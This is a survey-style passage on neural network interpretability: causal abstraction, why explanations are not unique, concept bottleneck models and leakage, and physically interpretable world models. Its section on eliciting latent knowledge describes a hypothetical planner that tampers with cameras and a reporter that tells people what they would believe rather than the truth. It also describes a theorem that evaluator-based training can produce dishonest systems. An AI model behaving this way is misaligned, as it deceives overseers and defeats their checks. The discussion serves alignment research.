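Nobody knows the map for a large network in advance, so researchers usually learn it by distributed alignment search, which adjusts an invertible map until swapping a variable's value between two inputs changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts. They report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on held-out pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes many other methods in the same terms, including sparse autoencoders and the copying of activations between inputs, so a weakness in the standard affects much of the field.

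### Matching almost any network to almost any algorithm

The adding network could fail the test because it had discarded information. Another network copies a, b and c into its hidden layer unchanged and then adds all three in one step, so it never computes a pairwise sum. The table shows what happens when an experimenter nonetheless takes a pairwise sum from the input (3, 5, 3) and puts it into the run on (1, 2, 4).

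| Proposed first step | Value put in | Values kept | Activations after the swap | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8 | b = 2, c = 4 | (6, 2, 4) | 12 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| b + c | 8 | a = 1, c = 4 | (1, 4, 4) | 9 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| a + c | 6 | b = 2, c = 4 | (2, 2, 4) | 8 | 6 + 2 = 8 |

All three algorithms pass for this and any other pair of inputs, although they conflict on what the network computes first. The maps are only sums and differences.

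The problem becomes general with more complicated maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, if the map can be an arbitrary invertible function and swaps use only values that real inputs produce. They also assume that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. They show that, ignoring rounding, transformers almost surely keep the inputs distinct before training.

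Roughly, an unrestricted map can compute the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm's step itself, and output an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The network need not implement the algorithm in this case, because the map already does.

Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. One task gives a language model a sentence like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which it should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear map, this algorithm matched randomly initialised Pythia models perfectly at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm could also be matched to the 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task. The largest model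 began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it with near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training.

The learned maps had limits. One task is to decide whether two pairs of vectors both contain equal vectors or both contain unequal ones. When Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm for this task that simply stores the first vector, accuracy stayed near 50%, apparently because the map was too small. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited set of examples.

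### Several explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same lack of uniqueness with much simpler maps. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list the candidate explanations instead of searching for one.

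They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that reproduce the network's output on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. On average, the neurons in a circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

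When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. It isn't known how well these results generalize to large language models, because nobody can list every explanation of a model that size.

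### Limits on the map and tests on new inputs

One reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those it was fitted to. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low, because the map had learned something about particular names rather than a general record of their order. Ordinary held-out sentences had not exposed this, so the new inputs must differ in a way that matters to the proposed concept. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach questions about which maps to allow. But the network that copies its inputs passes for all three algorithms on every input, so new inputs can't settle every case.

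Another reply is to restrict the map. The strictest rule gives each variable its own activations, with no recoding. This rule still accepts all three stories about the copying network, because a + b can be assigned the two activations that hold a and b, and likewise for the other pairs. It also rejects S in the first adding network, where S is spread over both activations. Researchers therefore usually allow linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions. In the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy with a linear map rose roughly as the model learned the task, which looks much more sensible than perfect accuracy from the start. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis for this reason but concede that they can't formally justify it. Researchers who use probes had the same argument about how complex a probe should be and never settled it.

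*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too. Its thought experiment adds one neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can pick out the diagonal between the neuron and this direction as a single variable.

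Suppose the gender neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Swapping the diagonal component from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" adds 2 to both values. The number direction goes from −1 to 1, and the model writes "are" instead of "is". Someone who looked only at the swap might conclude that the subject's gender controls the verb. But without the swap, the model writes "is" after both subjects, so gender doesn't control the verb. A false variable that mimicked a rule the model does follow would be harder to detect. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, the researchers found such variables in pretrained models, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

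More interventions can narrow the choice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which several circuits fit the same behaviour, but adding interventions on single components leaves only one. *Position* (2026) recommends that researchers state the assumptions behind a causal claim. A claim based on copying activations between inputs, for instance, rests on the assumption that the copying doesn't trigger a pathway that is inactive in normal use. Stating such assumptions would not remove the ambiguity, but readers could see what a claim depends on.

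Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. An explanation that predicts the output and lets people control it may be good enough, and physics has long used two formulations of mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. This seems right for someone who only wants to change the copying network's total, since any of the three algorithms would work. But someone who asks what the network computed before producing its output would get three incompatible answers.

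### Eliciting latent knowledge

In the cases so far, the experimenter has known the right value of each high-level variable. The hardest cases arise when a network represents something that no person can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will record. A planner uses the model to find actions whose predicted recordings look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that the recordings look fine whatever is happening. The model may represent the tampering, since it has to predict the cameras' output, but the tampering never appears in the recordings.

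An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, a further network that takes the prediction model's internal state s and a question q and returns an answer. People can supply correct answers for scenes they are able to check. At least two reporters would fit these answers perfectly:

- direct translation: R(s, q) = T(s, q), where T gives what the state represents about q
- human simulation: R(s, q) = B(video(s), q), where B gives what a person would believe about q after watching the predicted video

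T and B agree on every scene that people judge correctly, so training gives no reason to prefer one to the other. On a scene with a tampered camera, T answers that the room is empty, while B answers that everyone in it is happy. This is the identifiability problem again, because reliable labels are missing for the scenes where T and B disagree.

Restricting the reporter's complexity, as with alignment maps, helps only if translating the model's representation is simpler than predicting what an ordinary viewer would think. Translation could take more computation than prediction if the model represents the room in terms very different from human ones.

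Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem into a theorem. They separate a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which gives the value that the system itself considers most probable. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

Pr_A(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | what the system observes)

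where Pr_A is the probability under the system's own model of the world. They then ask what training produces when an evaluator rewards the answers that it judges to be correct.

If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the pattern of mistakes is learnable, every system that scores optimally with the evaluator will be dishonest, because the best policy is to reproduce the mistakes. Removing the mistakes doesn't guarantee an honest system. Suppose an engineer labels code samples as correct or faulty and gets every label right, but would miss subtle faults in code outside the training set. A system that detects faults and a system that predicts the engineer's labels earn the same reward during training. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no preference between equally capable systems may produce either one. They add that this also holds for systems that are not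 agents, including Bengio's proposed Scientist AI.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a system can be dishonest even after perfect feedback, but not that this is likely. It covers only training that depends solely on the system's behaviour, so it might not apply to a method that also examines internal states, if researchers can find the right states and check that they drive the answer. Before the theorem appeared, researchers had built language models with deliberately hidden knowledge to test such methods, and had trained language models to describe activations.

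Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables. If the system has no variable that corresponds to "happy", even the definition of an honest answer is unclear, and they leave that case to future work. Christiano is more hopeful about partial progress. In the abstract of a talk that Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, he argues that eliciting what a model knows would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely, even if it worked only in the easiest cases, in which it is fairly clear what the model knows and how to explain that to a person.

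## Experiments on models that predict through named concepts

To find a concept in a trained network, a researcher has to choose a map from activations to concepts, and too many maps pass the tests. A designer can avoid this problem by training the network to represent each concept in a known place. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) showed how to do this with modern deep networks. The idea was older but had fallen out of favour because networks that predicted answers directly from pixels were more accurate.

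### From X-ray to concepts to grade

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The encoder g turns an input x, such as a knee X-ray, into one value for each named concept, such as "bone spurs" or "narrowed joint space". The head f computes the output from those values and nothing else:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Training requires examples that people have labelled with both the concepts c and the correct output y. After training, the model needs only the input. Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to one neuron per concept and adding a penalty when a neuron disagrees with its label. The combined loss is

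L = Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

where L_Y measures errors in the output, L_C measures errors in each concept, and λ sets the weight of the concepts. They compared three ways of training:

- Independent training fits the encoder to the concept labels and, separately, fits the head to the true concepts. The head receives no predicted concepts until the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits the encoder first and then fits the head to the encoder's predictions, mistakes included.
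- Joint training minimises L for both parts at once, so errors in the output can also change the concept values.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts that radiologists also assess. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The table gives the errors on new images. For X-rays these are root-mean-square errors, which are roughly how far off a typical prediction is. An ordinary network has no concept layer, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

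| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays. On birds it reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, with the smallest drop under joint training. The probes made almost three times as many errors on bird concepts as the bottleneck models, which suggests that it is easier to build concepts into a model than to find them after training.

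The main attraction was that people could correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can change that one value and the head recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing some of the model's mistaken concept values with the labels in the data, which raised accuracy well above that of an ordinary network. They stress that a correction changes a value in the model, not the patient's knee. For example, swelling might accompany arthritis without causing it, and correcting that value could still improve the grade.

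The low concept error on birds doesn't necessarily mean that the encoder detects each attribute in the photograph. The original attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled "black wings", even in photographs that didn't show the wings. An encoder could therefore get the concept right by recognising a crow. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same bird and X-ray data and mapped the influential pixels. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) recounts in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that these maps showed an encoder can predict a concept accurately while relying on other features of the image.

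### Two species that share every concept

Suppose two equally common species share every named concept, including a red wing. A head that receives the true concepts gets the same input for both, so its accuracy on them can't exceed 50%. But the encoder outputs a probability for "red wing", which might be 0.91 for the first species and 0.97 for the second, perhaps because the second has a brighter wing. Both values correctly indicate a red wing, but a head that receives them can tell the species apart every time by using a threshold of 0.94.

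Joint training favors this arrangement. With the usual logarithmic loss, lowering the first species' value from 0.97 to 0.91 raises the concept loss from 0.03 to 0.09. Telling the species apart instead of guessing lowers the output loss by up to ln 2, or 0.69. The total loss therefore falls even when λ, the weight on the concept loss, is 1, and Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for the birds.

Suppose an expert looks at a photograph of the first species, confirms that the wing is red, and sets the value to 1. Since 1 is above 0.94, the head switches its answer to the second species, which is wrong even though her correction was accurate. If she does this for every photograph, accuracy on the two species falls from 100% to 50%.

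This is leakage, meaning that the concept's value carries information beyond the concept. It also undermines the explanation, because "the bird has a red wing" is true of both species and can't be why the model chose one over the other. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 would stop the leak here. So would independent training, since the head would have received only a 1 for both species during training.

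Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage by the accuracy that the concepts can't account for:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best predictor from true concepts, 0)

For the two species, Λ is 100 − 50 = 50 points. Kalampalikis and colleagues measured a Λ of 31.19 points on a real collection of clothing images. The eight concepts were broad categories such as "tops", which covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. A linear classifier given the true categories identified 60.00% of the items, while a concept bottleneck model identified 91.19%. The model's concept accuracy was 96.74%, which did not reveal the problem. As they corrected more of the model's concepts, its accuracy fell to the 60% that the true categories allow.

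They could prevent this leak by restricting which concepts affect which outputs. In their own model, CREAM, a designer specifies these restrictions, so that "T-shirt" might depend on "tops" but not on "shoes". With the restrictions, accuracy was about 57% and the surplus was zero. Without them, the surplus was 30.28 points, or 7.60 if the model treated rival categories as mutually exclusive. Much of the leaked information had evidently come through concepts irrelevant to the item.

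A model with a surplus of zero can still have leakage. In Koh and colleagues' data, the 112 bird attributes determine the species, so a predictor that uses the true concepts scores 100% and no model can exceed it, even if its concept values leak extra information. A more general test compares how much information a concept's value and its true label each hold about the output y. For the two species, the label "red wing" holds none, while the values 0.91 and 0.97 hold one bit. Researchers can only estimate these quantities in real models.

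### Concepts made of random letters

Labelling thousands of images by hand is expensive, so many newer models get their concept values from a vision-language model, which scores how well an image matches a phrase. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that the choice of phrases often makes hardly any difference to accuracy. On a task with 100 kinds of object, such models reached over 85% accuracy when the "concepts" were strings of random letters such as "yeoxs", and did about as well with terms from Roman law.

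The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let e(x) be the list of numbers that a pretrained network computes for an image. If a matrix W_c turns this list into concept values and a second matrix W_f turns those into class scores, the result is

W_f W_c e(x) = W e(x)

with a single matrix W = W_f W_c. When there are at least as many concepts as numbers in e(x), the head can usually undo W_c altogether and classify the image as if there were no concepts.

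Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the encoder, so the two matrices no longer merge. They report that the choice of concepts then affects accuracy. The non-linear step removes the algebraic shortcut but not leakage in general, since Koh and colleagues' encoders were non-linear too. Tapli and colleagues also recommend that researchers routinely rerun a concept model with irrelevant concepts, because if accuracy hardly changes, the names aren't explaining anything. This test seems more widely useful than the change to the encoder.

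### Should designers remove leakage?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, blame the training objective. It requires each value z_j to predict its concept c_j but doesn't require z_j to leave anything else out. In the worst case, z_j could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective. They therefore add a penalty for anything in z_j that the concept's label can't predict. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to

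γ (z_j − 3)² if the concept is present, and γ (z_j + 3)² if it is absent

where γ sets the strength and the number 3 is just a choice of scale. Both of the red-winged species would have the same target, 3, so the penalty would push their values together.

To test this, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known properties of the images from the concept list and measured how much the concept values revealed about them. The table shows their results for computer-drawn scenes and for birds. In the scenes, the task was to name an object's shape, and the withheld properties were the colours of the floor and wall. For the birds, they withheld 15 of 27 groups of attributes. "Revealed" is the percentage of the uncertainty about a withheld property that the concept values remove, beyond what the true concepts remove.

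| Model | Scenes: revealed | Scenes: accuracy | Birds: revealed | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Weak penalty | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The results on the scenes support the central claim because the concepts there carry little information about shape. Two models that round their concepts to 0 or 1 got only 29.7% right, so the ordinary bottleneck model must have got its perfect score from information that its concepts don't name. The weakly penalised model must also have used such information. It revealed almost nothing about the withheld floor and wall colours, but it must still have leaked the shape itself, which testing for those colours couldn't detect.

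The penalty did less on photographs. It reduced what the bird model revealed from 3.8% to 2.4%, and the figure for a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. The penalty did make corrections more reliable. Correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error in ordinary bottleneck models, whereas penalised models kept improving. Almudévar and colleagues regard the lost accuracy as a good sign because it shows that the model relies less on unnamed information, though it might be a problem in a hospital.

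Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the lost accuracy is the real problem. Labelling concepts is costly, and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. A model that uses only the named ones will therefore usually be inaccurate, and people are unlikely to adopt it. He proposes to keep the extra information as long as it is benign, which requires two conditions. Under sufficiency, the leaked part R contains everything in the input X that helps predict the output Y and that the concepts C lack:

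I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Here I(Y; R | C) is the information that R gives about Y once C is known. Localisation means that the information about each named concept stays in the part of the state that a correction changes. To encourage both, he adds a loss, L_int, that penalises wrong outputs after every concept has been set to its true value.

He tested this on birds with only 22 concepts. One model used L_int and had 500 extra unnamed numbers alongside the concepts. The other was an independently trained bottleneck model with little leakage. The first, leaky model identified 73.31% of the birds and the other 47.61%. Their concepts were about equally accurate. Given one photograph with a concept and one without, each model scored the photograph with the concept higher about 94% of the time. Corrections also improved the leaky model's results.

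Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky and non-leaky models shared 4.31 of the five, compared with 4.45 for two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting points. Without L_int, the overlap was 2.01. He concludes that if the non-leaky model counts as interpretable, the leaky one should too.

The comparison shows that the leaky model uses the named concepts in much the same way, but not that they account for most of its output. Hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the unnamed numbers presumably supply most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that when the list of concepts is incomplete, they can't fully explain the predictions of even a model without leakage. The second point seems wrong for a strict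 bottleneck, because its concepts determine the model's answer even if they don't determine the correct one.

### Corrections that help in the end and hurt on the way

L_int concerns the case in which someone corrects every concept. In practice a doctor would check two or three. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, with Espinosa Zarlenga among the authors, studied what happens in between. They define the harm of correcting a set S of concepts as the change in average loss,

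η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the loss after the correction and R_∅ the loss before it. A positive value means that accurate corrections made the model worse on average.

They prove that the two conditions for benign leakage don't rule this out. Suppose, for example, that a model has one concept, "red wing", and one unnamed number z, and its head outputs "species A" when the two are equal and "species B" when they differ. For a photograph of species A, which has a red wing, the encoder wrongly outputs 0 for the wing but also outputs z = 0, so the answer is right. If an expert corrects the wing to 1, z stays at 0 and the head outputs "species B". The head had learned to use the concept's errors together with z, so correcting the concept alone made the answer wrong.

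In the theorem, the encoder gets the concept wrong with some probability p. Localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency fails by an amount that approaches zero as p does. Yet correcting the concept can raise the squared error by at least n × p, for any n. At p = 1%, for example, sufficiency fails by about 0.08 bits, but with n = 1,000 the error rises by at least 10. Such cases may be rare in practice, so Verghese and colleagues also looked for harm in trained models.

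They drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from the bird data and trained three leaky models on each. There are too many possible subsets of 50 concepts to test them all, so they followed 512 random orders of correction. To reduce harm along the way, they also introduced a loss that penalises any single correction that makes the output worse:

L_mono = E[ max(loss after correcting one more concept − loss before, 0) ]

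| | No extra loss | L_int | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm after all corrections | 0.0198 | −0.0019 | not stated |
| Average of the worst harm on the way | not stated | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with a harmful stage | not stated | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Species accuracy before corrections | 77.94% | 78.21% | 78.11% |

With L_int alone, correcting every concept helped slightly, but 91.2% of the correction orders gave a higher loss at some stage than no correction did. That figure includes any increase, however small, and the worst increase averaged only 0.0054. These losses are averaged over many photographs, so a correction that is harmless on average can still ruin the prediction for one bird. Corrections did more harm when the concept list left more about the species unexplained.

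These results partly support both sides. Leakage that meets Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions can still make corrections backfire, as Almudévar and colleagues feared. But L_mono removed most of the measured harm while leaving the leakage in place and lowering accuracy by no more than about a tenth of a point. Training a model to handle corrections therefore seems a more promising way to make it correctable than removing all the extra information. Even if corrections work well, though, the named concepts can't completely explain an output while the extra information remains.

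### Side channels for what has no name

A designer can give unnamed information a separate route to the output instead of leaving it mixed into the concept values. The head then computes ŷ = f(c, z), where z is an unrestricted list of numbers called a side channel. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains that designers do this because the concepts limit a strict bottleneck's accuracy, and extra information lifts that limit. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out the drawback that nobody can change one concept in isolation if the input also reaches the output another way.

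The gain can be large. On the clothing images, CREAM's accuracy was 57.10% without a side channel and 92.43% with one, about the same as an unrestricted network's 92.68%. To keep the head from ignoring the concepts, Kalampalikis and colleagues switch off the whole side channel at random during training. They then measure how much the output relies on the concepts by

CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_y)

where φ_c and φ_y are the contributions of the concepts and the side channel. Each contribution is an average over adding that channel first and adding it second. Suppose the concepts alone would reduce the loss by 6, the side channel alone by 9, and both together by 9. The concepts contribute 6 if they come first and nothing if they come second, so φ_c is 3. The side channel contributes 9 or 3, so φ_y is 6, and CCI is one third.

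Switching the side channel off more often raised CCI and increased the effect of corrections. Kalampalikis and colleagues require a CCI above 0.5, which still allows unnamed numbers to get almost half of the credit. The share also depends on the answer. The side channel varied a lot for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the categories don't distinguish from similar items, but hardly at all for trousers and dresses. A concept-based explanation is therefore nearly complete for trousers but omits the deciding factor for shirts.

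An ordinary side channel stays fixed when someone corrects a concept, which is what went wrong with the red wing and z. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, let it change as well. Their model learns how the concepts and the unnamed variables vary together, and uses this to update the second when someone corrects the first. With one concept and one unnamed variable, the update is

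new r = r + (covariance of r and c ÷ variance of c) × (corrected c − c)

If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance 1, raising the concept's score from −1 to 2 raises r by 1.5.

Marcou and colleagues tested the model on birds, using 22 concepts, and on 50 kinds of animal, using only nine. The table gives accuracy before any correction. The embedding model replaces each concept's single number with a long list of numbers, which makes a lot of leakage possible.

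| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 64.77% | 92.50% |
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 84.91% | 76.20% |
| Bottleneck with concepts rounded to 0 or 1 | 47.87% | 68.20% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.77% | 91.87% |
| Marcou and colleagues' model | 68.20% | 91.77% |

On the animals, Marcou and colleagues' model beats the classifier that uses true concepts by almost 16 points, so it clearly draws on unnamed information. On the birds, it scores below that classifier, and the surplus measure Λ would be zero despite the 20 unnamed variables. Its accuracy passed 90%, more than the 22 true concepts can support by themselves, only after the researchers corrected all the concepts.

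They also enlarged the side channel to 500 unnamed variables and trained the model without L_int. The model predicted the concepts as well as before, but correcting them left its accuracy almost unchanged. Its concept layer therefore described the bird accurately but had almost no influence on the answer. With L_int, corrections worked about as well with 500 variables as with 20.

### Bottlenecks for language

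No fixed list of concepts would fit a language model, so one option is to discover them. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts with a pool of unnamed features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder, and a black-box model as a teacher. Each round compares the bottleneck model with the teacher and uses the inputs on which they disagree to add the feature that best explains the bottleneck's failures. The finished model can use a few concepts on easy inputs and more on hard ones. On six image and two text datasets, it needed fewer concepts than other methods that don't use labels, and its accuracy stayed close to the black box's. Short lists matter because people can take in only a limited number of concepts, but the discovered features still need names.

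The other option is to use one channel for known concepts and another for everything else. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a design of this kind from earlier work on generative models. An extra loss pushes the two channels' vectors to be at right angles, so that the second channel will carry different information from the first.

The unknown channel can copy the known channel even when their vectors are at right angles. For example, if the known channel holds (c, 0) and the unknown channel holds (0, c), the vectors are at right angles for every value of c, but both contain c. A head could read c from the unknown channel instead of the known one, in which case changing the named concept would have no effect.

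*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a more direct method, adversarial training. A second network is trained to recover the concepts from the side channel, while the model is trained to prevent that recovery. This would detect the copied c, though a more capable network might still recover concepts that the second network missed. The survey also covers Codebook Features, which passes information through a discrete bottleneck learned without concept labels. Discrete codes can't carry distinctions as fine as that between 0.91 and 0.97, but they need names too.

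Espinosa Zarlenga sees a link to work on language models that have no bottleneck. When researchers steer such a model by changing one feature of a sparse autoencoder, they leave the rest of the activation in place, so the model keeps its abilities. He counts this as benign leakage if the feature really contains the concept and the rest of the model responds to it.

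## Experiments on agents and sequence models that track the state of a world

An AI system that plays a game or drives a car must track a changing situation, so it needs both a state and a rule for updating that state. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) sorts such systems by which of the two a person can read. In many neural models, both are lists of numbers. In others, the state consists of symbols but a neural network updates it, so we may know what situation the model represents without knowing why it predicts the next one. The paper's own system, the Apperception Engine, uses symbols for both.

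### One set of readings, three theories

The Apperception Engine takes a short sequence of sensor readings and searches for the smallest set of objects, starting facts and rules that would produce it. In one example there are two sensors, a and b. Both are on at step 1, only b is on at step 2, only a is on at step 3, and then the cycle repeats. Evans and colleagues give three theories that fit:

- Each sensor has its own cycle of two steps on and one step off, and b runs one step behind a.
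- The sensors and a hidden cell c form a ring, and each copies the value that its left neighbour had one step earlier.
- The sensors move around a ring of two black cells and one white cell, and a sensor is on while it is in a black cell.

In all three, both sensors are on at step 1 and a is off at step 2. They differ in why this happens and in what would happen if someone intervened. The last column below shows how switching b off at step 1 would affect a.

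| Theory | Why a is off at step 2 | a at step 3, after the change to b |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cycles | a has had its two steps on | on |
| Ring with a hidden cell | c was off at step 1 | off |
| Moving sensors | a moves into the white cell | on if we move b to the white cell, off if we paint b's cell white |

Someone who can read only "both sensors are on" therefore can't tell what would have changed a. Reading the hidden cell as well wouldn't be enough to tell, because a neural network could have memorised the cycle's three situations and might do anything in a fourth.

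The engine picks the shortest theory. On its measure of length, the ring with a hidden cell scores 12 and the others 16 and 17, so it chooses the ring. A test on cellular automata showed that the shortest theory isn't always the right one. Each automaton was a row of 11 cells that switch on or off depending on their own value and their two neighbours' values. The engine had to predict the whole row at the last step without being told which cells were neighbours. It succeeded for 249 of the 256 possible automata. For one of them, it reduced a table of eight cases to two rules: an "off" cell switches on if its right neighbour is on, and an "on" cell switches off if both its neighbours are on. For the other seven automata, it found theories that were just as readable as the correct ones and fitted every reading it had received, but predicted the last row wrongly.

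The engine also predicted 23 of 30 letter sequences and 22 of 30 rhythms and tunes. It failed on the other eight rhythms and tunes because it ran out of time or memory before finding any theory. Its symbols don't come with meanings, though. For "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" it invented two properties, p₁ and p₂, and Evans and colleagues had to work out from the rules that the properties represent whether someone is pressing a note. That is easy with six rules but harder with the 16 rules and 44 conditions that the engine needed for a mazurka rhythm.

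It also had a lot of help. The researchers supplied a series of templates for the theories in each domain. The readings were already symbols, and each input averaged less than 300 bits, whereas a camera image contains far more information and no symbols.

### World models with physical quantities

*Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2024) is about world models that take images as input. Such a model encodes an image as a state, predicts the next state from it and the chosen action, and decodes the prediction into a new image. Researchers usually judge these models by their predicted images, but nearly identical images can come from quite different physical states. Mao and colleagues therefore require some of the numbers in the state to correspond to physical quantities, such as position and angle, and to change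 according to the laws of physics.

The researchers collected 60,000 trajectories of at least 50 steps for each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and driving a small racing car. Exact labels are hard to get from real sensors, so they used deliberately imprecise ones. They shifted each true value by a random amount, drew 50 samples from an interval around the shifted value, and trained the encoder to match the samples' average. The interval covered up to 10% of the quantity's range. Even imprecise labels fix which number in the encoder's output represents position, so they also remove the ambiguity that arises when the learned variables can be rotated.

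The update rule takes two successive states, because a single image doesn't show speed:

ẑ_{t+2} = φ(z_t, z_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, θ)

Here a is the action and θ contains unknown constants such as mass. People supply the form of φ, and training finds only θ. As a simplified example, suppose a cart without a pole is at 1.00 m and then, 0.02 seconds later, at 1.02 m, while the controller pushes it with a force of 10 newtons. Its next position is

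1.02 + 0.02 + (10/m) × 0.02²

where m is its mass in kilograms. If the cart turns up at 1.042 m, m must be 2. A person can read the forecast as well as the state, since 0.020 m of the movement comes from the cart's existing speed and 0.002 m from the push.

Mao and colleagues compared four encoders. One-stage encoders learn to represent the image and the physical quantities together, while two-stage encoders learn to represent the image first and then extract the quantities. Each type can use continuous numbers or a fixed set of discrete codes. The table gives the mean squared error between the encoder's values and the average labels.

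| Encoder | Car, exact labels | Car, 10% intervals | Lander, exact labels | Lander, 10% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage, continuous | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| One-stage, discrete | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Two-stage, continuous | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Two-stage, discrete | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The two-stage discrete encoder did best in all four columns, although with 5% intervals a one-stage encoder beat it on the lander. Only the columns for exact labels measure the distance from the true state. With vague labels, even an encoder that recovered the true state perfectly would show some error, because the labels differ from the true state.

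Mao and colleagues report that the learned constants came close to the true ones, which is good evidence that the state and the rule fit together. This check covers only the cart and the lander, because the equations used for the car are approximate and nobody knows their true constants. The method also requires someone to know the form of the equations in advance, which is reasonable for a cart but not for a conversation. The readable state explains the model's forecasts but not how actions are chosen. A separately trained controller chooses them from images, and it need not use the same quantities.

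### Small machines extracted from game-playing agents

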